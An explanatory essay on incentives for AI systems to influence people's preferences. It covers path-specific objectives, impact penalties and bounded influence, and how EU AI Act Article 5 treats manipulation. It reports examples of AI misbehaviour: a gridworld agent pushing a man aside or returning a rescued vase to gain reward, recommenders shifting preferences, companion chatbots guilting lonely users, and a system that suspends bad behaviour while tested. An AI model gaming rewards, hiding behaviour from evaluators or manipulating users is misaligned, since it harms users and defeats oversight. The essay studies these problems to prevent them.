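Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call parts of the world delicate if they are both hard to score and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. To reward a recommender for giving people good beliefs, its designers would have to rank beliefs, which they may be unable to do and perhaps shouldn't try. Farquhar and colleagues remove the system's incentive to influence the delicate variable instead of looking for a better way to score it.

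For the panda recommender, the construction goes as follows.

1. The designers draw the causal influence diagram and mark the user's opinion as delicate.
2. They delete every arrow that carries the system's influence to her opinion. No route then leads from the posts through her opinion to the clicks, which rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinion.
3. They choose a default feed, such as cats, and work out what her opinion would be after seeing it.
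4. They score every feed by the clicks it would get if she held that opinion.
5. They train the system to get the highest score.

If b is the default feed, the system chooses the feed a that maximises

$$E_a[U_{O_b}]$$

where $O_b$ is the user's opinion after the default feed. Seeing pandas can still change what she thinks, because the arrow is missing only from the diagram behind the score.

When 40% of users click on the first panda post, pandas score 0.66 and cats 0.97, so the system switches from pandas to cats. It no longer changes anyone's opinion of pandas, but the site's real clicks fall from 2.0 to 0.97 per user. When 60% of users click on the first panda post, the system still shows pandas, so the method does not protect any users from the influence.

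The choice also depends on the default policy. Suppose that 40% of users click on the first panda post, and the designers take the site's existing policy of showing pandas as the default. The system then chooses pandas again, and only because panda posts change people's minds. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a default policy that the designers trust.

They describe three ways to estimate what the delicate variable would do by default. The most principled is to simulate it under the default policy. If that is too difficult, designers can use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or assume that it does not change. The estimate must not depend on what the system is about to do, or the incentive would return. For a system that makes a series of decisions, experiments alone cannot identify the right score, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions.

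In the first of two experiments, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets the agent there late and earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a man is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short path. The agent with a path-specific objective scores its plans as if the man would stay where he is, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path.

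The researchers then made this agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the man in by accident. When it did, it took the short path, since he was no longer in the way, and its average reward rose to 1.43. They also calculated a score with a penalty of 11 for pushing him, a penalty they had not used in training. On this score, the path-specific agent with random actions averaged 0.9, and the ordinary agent got −1. The path-specific agent doesn't push the man in to clear the path, but it will take advantage of his absence, and nothing in the score used in training would make it help him out.

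The other experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site, because a site can fairly earn loyalty through good service. They changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy during training, so that changing readers' interests did not raise a recommender's score. Readers' interests then changed less than under the ordinary score, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer.

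Interests still changed. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they like, which makes them like those topics more. Even random recommendations caused some change. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy was to keep moving recommenders between groups of readers, so that each one benefited less from changes it had caused. In the new experiment, this slowed the change at first but eventually increased it, because the recommenders became more accurate.

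A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and meet influences from many directions. But they also imagine a user who happens to be most interested in posts that would radicalise him. A system trained only to interest him would radicalise him without aiming to. One such example is enough to show that a variable is unstable, whereas stability is hard to prove. Players' opinion of the mace in the mobile game is unstable in this sense.

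### Charging for the effect

An impact penalty also covers effects that the system gains nothing by causing. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent's reward at each step is

$$r - \beta d$$

where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline, and β determines how much that distance costs. An agent crossing a room gains only a little time by walking through a vase, so a modest penalty is enough to save the vase. An agent making an omelette can't do it without breaking eggs, so it breaks them and accepts the penalty.

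Suppose the panda system gains a point for each click and loses λ points for each user whose opinion changes. When 40% of users click on the first panda post, the panda feed scores 2.0 − 0.4λ on average. The cat feed scores 0.97, so it becomes the better choice once λ exceeds about 2.6.

| Chance of a click on the first panda post | What the designers score before the penalty | Cats win when λ is above |
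|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Actual clicks | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | Actual clicks | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | Clicks if opinions never changed | 0.7 |

When the system is scored on actual clicks, a penalty of 3 stops it from changing the opinions of 40% of its users but not from changing the opinions of 60%, because the larger change brings in enough extra clicks to outweigh the penalty.

The last row combines the penalty with a path-specific objective. Because the system no longer gets credit for clicks that depend on changed opinions, a much smaller penalty is enough. If the site also had the dull panda posts, even the smallest penalty would protect users' opinions, because those posts score as well as the charming ones before the penalty is applied.

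Carey points out that an impact penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable it protects. Suppose the penalty is 3 and 40% of users click on the first panda post. The system shows cats, changes nobody's opinion of pandas and scores 0.97. If it still showed cats but its users had the opinions they would have had after seeing pandas, it would lose 1.2 points on average and score −0.23. This difference gives the system an incentive to control opinion, in this case by keeping it unchanged.

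This is harmless if the system only has to show cats. It is more worrying if people's opinions are changing for other reasons. Suppose a popular film makes half the users like pandas, and the penalty measures how far each user's opinion has moved since she joined. The system could then reduce the penalty by putting those users off pandas again, perhaps with posts about mothers that abandon their cubs.

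Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent only had to walk to a goal. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once the customer had eaten it.

Designers can solve that problem by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but this creates another problem. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. The agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. A health app rewarded for getting a man to give up smoking could likewise gain by getting him to start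 again once it had earned the reward.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, so that the agent is penalized for an effect once, when it causes it. They also measure distance from the baseline by how much harder it has become to reach every possible state, so that more damage brings a larger penalty. If the penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, it would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. This combination avoided all the failures they tested for, but they used very simple grid worlds and don't claim to have solved the whole problem.

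Carey thinks the incentive to keep a variable from changing is sometimes useful. If political activists are posting material that pushes people towards extremism, a site's owner may want its recommender to suppress that material, even though the recommender isn't causing the change. A path-specific objective would give the recommender no incentive to do so. But an owner who uses a penalty this way is deliberately keeping other people's opinions from changing, which is an exercise of power even by Bertrand Russell's strict definition.

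### Forecasting changes in preferences

Designers have to predict how a system would change people's preferences if they want to penalise that change before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model infers a user's preferences from her history and predicts her next choice. The researchers can add that choice to her history and repeat the process to forecast how her preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

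They compare the forecast with two kinds of change that they consider relatively safe: no change at all, and the "natural" change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which they use as an approximation to having no recommender. Their penalty is the difference between how much the chosen items engage users given their actual preferences and how much the same items would engage them given the safe ones. Subtracting this penalty amounts to averaging three engagement scores, one for each set of preferences. The two scores for safe preferences work much like a path-specific objective, but the score for actual preferences still rewards influence.

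The researchers tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so easier to engage, when their tastes moved in certain directions. The table shows total engagement for recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Recommender trained for | Engagement with actual preferences | With original preferences | With natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
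| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement, but with items that people would have found worthless given their original tastes. The penalty raised the sum of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05, as expected, since the penalised recommender was designed to maximise that sum. However, the penalised recommender got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one, and less than the recommender trained for immediate engagement, so a site's operators might be reluctant to adopt it.

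More usefully, the forecasts were good enough to train on. When the researchers trained recommenders only on the model's predictions and then tested them on the simulated users, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. A site could in principle do the same with its own records, without first experimenting on its customers. However, the method requires assumptions about how people's preferences determine their choices, and the researchers had set up the simulation so that recommenders would gain from changing people's preferences.

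Results from simulated people may not carry over to real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that simulated users were more sycophantic than real people and more like one another. The users in the recommender experiments by Farquhar, Carroll and their colleagues are simpler, since a few equations determine how their preferences change. These experiments are good evidence that the methods work as intended when the assumptions hold, but weak evidence of how much the methods would protect real users.

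### A limit on total influence

A penalty lets a system buy as much influence as it can afford. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a fixed limit, which they call bounded influence. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance at time t between the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system's policy and under a baseline policy. The designers may use only policies for which

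$$\sum_t \Delta_t \leq B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_t \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t$$

where B is a budget for influence over the whole period and $\delta_{\max}$ is a limit at each step.

A limit of this kind affects the panda system quite differently from a penalty of 3. Suppose the system may change the opinions of at most half its users. If 40% click on the first panda post, it can show pandas to everybody. If 60% click, it can show them to at most five in six users, however many clicks it would gain by showing them to the rest.

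Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each step to control how fast preferences change, but $\Delta_t$ measures how far a person is from the baseline, not how far she has moved since the previous step. A system could therefore take her all the way to the limit in a single step. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If the steps are weeks, a lasting shift of one point in the first week will have used up 52 points by the end of the year. And because the formula compares expected preferences, it would miss a feed equally likely to push someone to either political extreme.

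Designers could fix these problems by measuring the change between steps and comparing whole distributions instead of averages. Kanwal and Tran call their proposal a sketch and do not specify the distance, the baseline or either limit. They report no experiments, so bounded influence has much less evidence behind it than path-specific objectives or impact penalties, which researchers have at least tried in simulations.

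### Letting people change their minds

A user could reasonably object to any method that tries to keep people as they are, arguing that her preferences are hers to change and that a site does her no harm by introducing her to pandas. Carroll and colleagues raised this objection to their own work, warning that nobody should want a recommender that actively keeps users' preferences static.

Some methods that ignore changes in preferences still give a system an incentive to influence people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would want to see nothing else if he came to believe them. If designers record his preferences while he is a believer and keep scoring the system by them, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, it will draw him back in.

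Scoring a system by a person's original preferences can also change those preferences, even though the system has no incentive to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system scored by his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it even when he wanted to stop.

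A path-specific objective leaves the most room for people to change, provided that the designers update the delicate variable before each decision. The system then gains nothing by causing or preventing a change, but it responds to changes that have already happened, as the agent did when the man was in the river. For example, it can start showing pandas to someone who has come to love them. Carey recommends this approach for sites that want to let users discover new interests without being manipulated. An impact penalty with a do-nothing baseline does not penalise changes that would have happened without the system, but it penalises every change the system causes, including welcome ones.

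These methods help little when the system's purpose is to change people. A tutor scored as if its pupils could learn nothing from it would have no reason to teach. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider allowing influence only if every version of the person, before and after any possible change, would consider the result at least as good as having no system. This rule could permit a good tutor, but the two versions of Bob disagree so completely that the system could only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives using small worked examples and concluded that each one either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical.

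Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing the baseline to suit the purpose. Designers might compare an AI tutor with a human tutor, for instance, instead of with no teaching. They also recognise that leaving people alone can be the wrong baseline when their existing preferences are harming them. For example, a recommender could meet the strictest limit on influence by leaving a gambling addict as addicted as he would have been without it.

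## How European law treats intended and unintended distortion of behaviour

Kanwal and Tran could leave their limits on influence unspecified because the limits were not binding, but the European Union had to settle on a wording when it banned some uses of AI to manipulate people. The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting people who are vulnerable in certain ways. Both apply to AI systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, a phrase that covers both intended and incidental influence. But one of the other conditions mentions purpose, and another excludes a great deal of influence of both kinds.

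### What the prohibitions require

The ban applies to providers, which put AI systems on the market, and to deployers, which use them. An authority has to establish every element in the table and a plausible causal link between them.

| Element | Point (a) | Point (b) | Is a purpose necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Only for "purposefully manipulative" techniques |
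| Distortion | Has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour | The same | No |
| Decision | Appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Not required | No |
| Harm | Causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | The same | No |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the EU's executive interprets each element. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

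The Commission reads "purposefully" to include techniques that "objectively aim" to control people's behaviour in ways that undermine their free choice, although the word seems to require that somebody meant to manipulate. An outsider could presumably infer such an aim from how the technique works, just as one can tell from a casino's hidden exits and missing clocks that the building keeps people gambling, without knowing what the architect was thinking. Subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice, are covered even without such an aim. So are deceptive techniques, since false information counts if it has the effect of deceiving people.

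The objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider or the deployer. In the Commission's view, it can also belong to the AI system itself, because the Act recognises that a system can have implicit objectives that nobody programmed. This objective differs from the system's "intended purpose", which is the use for which the provider offers it. For example, a company may want its chatbot to wear down customers' resistance but is unlikely to state that aim in the instructions.

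The effect is enough even without any such objective. The Commission describes a well-being chatbot whose provider only wants to help people live healthily. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water, they could reasonably be expected to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and the provider has not taken appropriate precautions. The provider need not have intended the advice or the harm.

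Point (b) doesn't require an impaired decision because, according to the Commission, children and the other people it protects already have less capacity to make informed decisions. The system must still exploit their vulnerability, which the Commission takes to mean objectively making use of it. A system that treats poor people worse because of biased training data doesn't automatically exploit them. But if the provider knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm, and does nothing to correct it, the Commission thinks the provider should count as exploiting them. Dennis Wrong similarly counts a side effect as an exercise of power if it was foreseen.

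### Recital 29 and factors nobody could foresee

The Act begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for its rules and help courts interpret them. According to Recital 29, a manipulative or exploitative practice can be prohibited even if the provider or deployer didn't intend significant harm, as long as the harm results from the practice. If a company manipulates people into staying online all night and they become ill, it can't defend itself by saying that it didn't intend the illness.

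The recital also covers distortion that results from factors outside the AI system and beyond the provider's or deployer's control. In such cases, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour. These are factors that may not be reasonably foreseeable, so the provider or deployer could not have reduced the risk.

This is a strange addition to a rule that doesn't require intention. Read literally, it would only prevent an authority from presuming that the company's objective was to distort behaviour, and the authority could still rely on the effect. The Commission instead reads the passage as being about causes. In its example, a user becomes depressed because of something in his personal life that the provider could not have known about. The provider is not responsible, because the system didn't cause the depression.

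The Commission also considers it particularly relevant whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took appropriate steps to prevent it. This is close to Steven Lukes's test of what an agent could have found out. But the article itself doesn't mention foreseeability, so a system that actually causes significant harm seems to satisfy the last element even if nobody could have predicted the harm. If a chatbot's tone of voice harmed people in a way science didn't yet know about, as the first cigarettes did, the article's wording and the Commission's guidelines could lead to different answers.

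### Manipulation without a manipulator

The Commission explicitly includes systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It says a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers earns it better ratings. A system may similarly learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. One of the Commission's examples is a system that detects when someone is testing it, suspends its undesirable behaviour and resumes it after the test.

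The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental". It would not call such behaviour purposefully manipulative, as long as the company has taken appropriate precautions wherever significant harm is reasonably likely. Similarly, chatbots that invent facts by mistake may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users about the system's limitations, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

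Under the condition about precautions, two systems could incidentally manipulate people in the same way, and only the one with the careless provider would lose this protection. Its manipulation might then count as purposeful because of something the provider failed to do. This stretches the meaning of "purposefully" considerably, but it avoids rewarding ignorance. The mining company that skipped its groundwater survey to save money would gain no advantage under such a rule.

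### Two chatbots for lonely people

Suppose a company designs a companion chatbot called Robin to identify users who have nobody else to talk to. When these users try to leave, Robin tells them that it will be miserable without them. The company wants them to stay and buy a more expensive subscription. After a few months, some have stopped seeing their friends and have spent their savings, and a few are seriously ill from lack of sleep.

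Robin very probably violates point (a). Its designers chose a technique that works on users' guilt, with the objective of changing what they do. The technique has also impaired users' decisions if the guilt substantially reduced their ability to decide for themselves and they would otherwise have logged off and kept their money. The harm is clearly significant. The Commission gives a similar example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which may lead to suicidal behaviour.

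Point (b) wouldn't protect these users just because they are lonely. The Commission reasons that anybody can be lonely, so loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation. If Robin targeted lonely children, point (b) would apply, and the authority would not need to show that Robin had impaired their ability to make an informed decision.

Another company trains its chatbot, Wren, to keep conversations going for as long as possible. Nobody at the company thinks about loneliness. Wren learns from the engagement data that sad goodbyes keep isolated people talking, and its users end up in the same state as Robin's.

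Under Bertrand Russell's definition, Robin's company exercised power over these users' friendships only if it wanted them to lose touch with their friends, and the same is true of Wren's. The AI Act also treats the companies alike, but because the effect can replace the objective. An email from one of Robin's designers could establish that company's objective. Wren probably violates point (a) too, but to prove it an authority would need to show what the goodbyes did to people, perhaps by comparing users who heard them with users who got a plain "good night".

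Wren's company might argue that the manipulation was incidental. This is hard to accept if the training rewarded sad goodbyes *because* they kept people there, since the influence was then a means to a higher score. The argument would be stronger if Wren had learned its goodbyes from romantic novels in its training data and they made no difference to the length of conversations. Any influence on users would then be a side effect in the formal sense. But the Commission, which doesn't define "incidental", lists learning from manipulative training data as one of the ways a system can come to manipulate people without anyone intending it, so it can't mean quite the same thing by the word as the causal diagrams do.

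In either version, the company would still need to have taken precautions. It would struggle to call emotional dependence unforeseeable now that researchers have run experiments on how chatbots affect people's relationships and the Commission has used dependence as an example.

Authorities must also decide whose reaction matters. The Commission suggests asking how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. This test could miss a system like the one trained by Williams and colleagues, which encouraged drug use only among the few users who welcomed it. The Commission therefore allows authorities to examine how personalised manipulation affects particular individuals.

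### The older rule in consumer law

The EU already had a rule based on effects in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices that are capable of making consumers take a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have taken. According to the Commission, an authority doesn't have to prove that the practice changed anybody's behaviour, only that it was likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts that decision. The Court of Justice has defined the average consumer as reasonably well informed and observant, but accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can impair such a person's decisions.

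The Commission recommends using the directive to help interpret the AI Act, but the two rules cover different cases. Suppose a hotel website's software learns that people book faster when it tells them only one room is left, whether or not this is true. A woman who would have kept looking pays €90 for a room. The directive can apply whether or not the website's staff wanted the false message. The AI Act's prohibition almost certainly doesn't apply, because losing €90 is not a significant harm for most people.

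The AI Act can help when consumer law is of little use because the person harmed hasn't bought anything. For example, a charity's free chatbot might learn to please people by falsely reassuring them about their health, and a man might stop taking his heart medicine as a result. The Act protects people outside commercial settings and covers physical and psychological harm as well as financial loss.

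### Whether the rule is too vague or too broad

Before the manipulation ban became law, critics worried that its terms were vague. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed defining an informed decision as one that involves comprehension, accurate information, the absence of manipulation and an understanding of the AI's influence. Including the absence of manipulation makes the definition circular if one then uses impaired decisions to identify manipulation. The Commission's later definition avoids this. It requires people to understand the relevant information, including the available options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on their behaviour. Very few people meet that standard when they choose what to watch next, so the ban's reach depends heavily on what counts as "appreciably" impairing an informed decision.

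A different objection is that effective persuasion, such as a good bicycle advertisement, also causes people to do things they would not otherwise have done. Recital 29 addresses this partly by providing that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The Commission adds that persuasion is done openly and leaves people able to evaluate it, whereas manipulation is usually covert. The Commission would even allow an app to teach a language by subliminal techniques if users knew about them and freely agreed.

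Most ordinary persuasion would be outside the ban anyway because it causes no significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a music service that infers its listeners' moods and picks songs to match, without playing too many depressing ones. To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting it is, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the people affected are. The panda recommender would be allowed under almost any reading of the ban, since becoming fond of pandas does very little harm. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the legislators wanted to avoid unnecessary prohibitions, and that systems outside the ban often still face the Act's special controls on high-risk AI.

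The harm threshold is a good answer to the worry about bicycles, but it has drawbacks. According to the Commission, the ban exists to protect people's autonomy, yet it would allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because the benefits outweigh the discomfort. The threshold also excludes small effects on very many people. The number of people affected is relevant, but the Commission insists that the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. A chatbot that made ten million people slightly less satisfied with their friends would probably be allowed. The threshold narrows the ban but doesn't make its limits much clearer, because the Act doesn't define "significant".

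### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended Article 5 without changing points (a) and (b). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

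The legislators were much more explicit about intention this time. A provider breaks the new rule if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of generating the material, so accidental generation doesn't count. The division makes sense because a provider can test a system before releasing it, while someone who types in an innocent request may not know what the system will produce. This division is also easier to apply than an exception for whatever is "merely incidental".

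There is little evidence yet of how authorities will apply the older prohibitions. These have applied since 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August, but early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that nobody had announced any action. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) mentions no cases either. It reports the Commission's announcement that enforcement against manipulative systems would begin on 2 August 2026, shared among the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on either point by December 2026, so a company like Wren's can't yet know whether a court would accept the Commission's exception for incidental manipulation.
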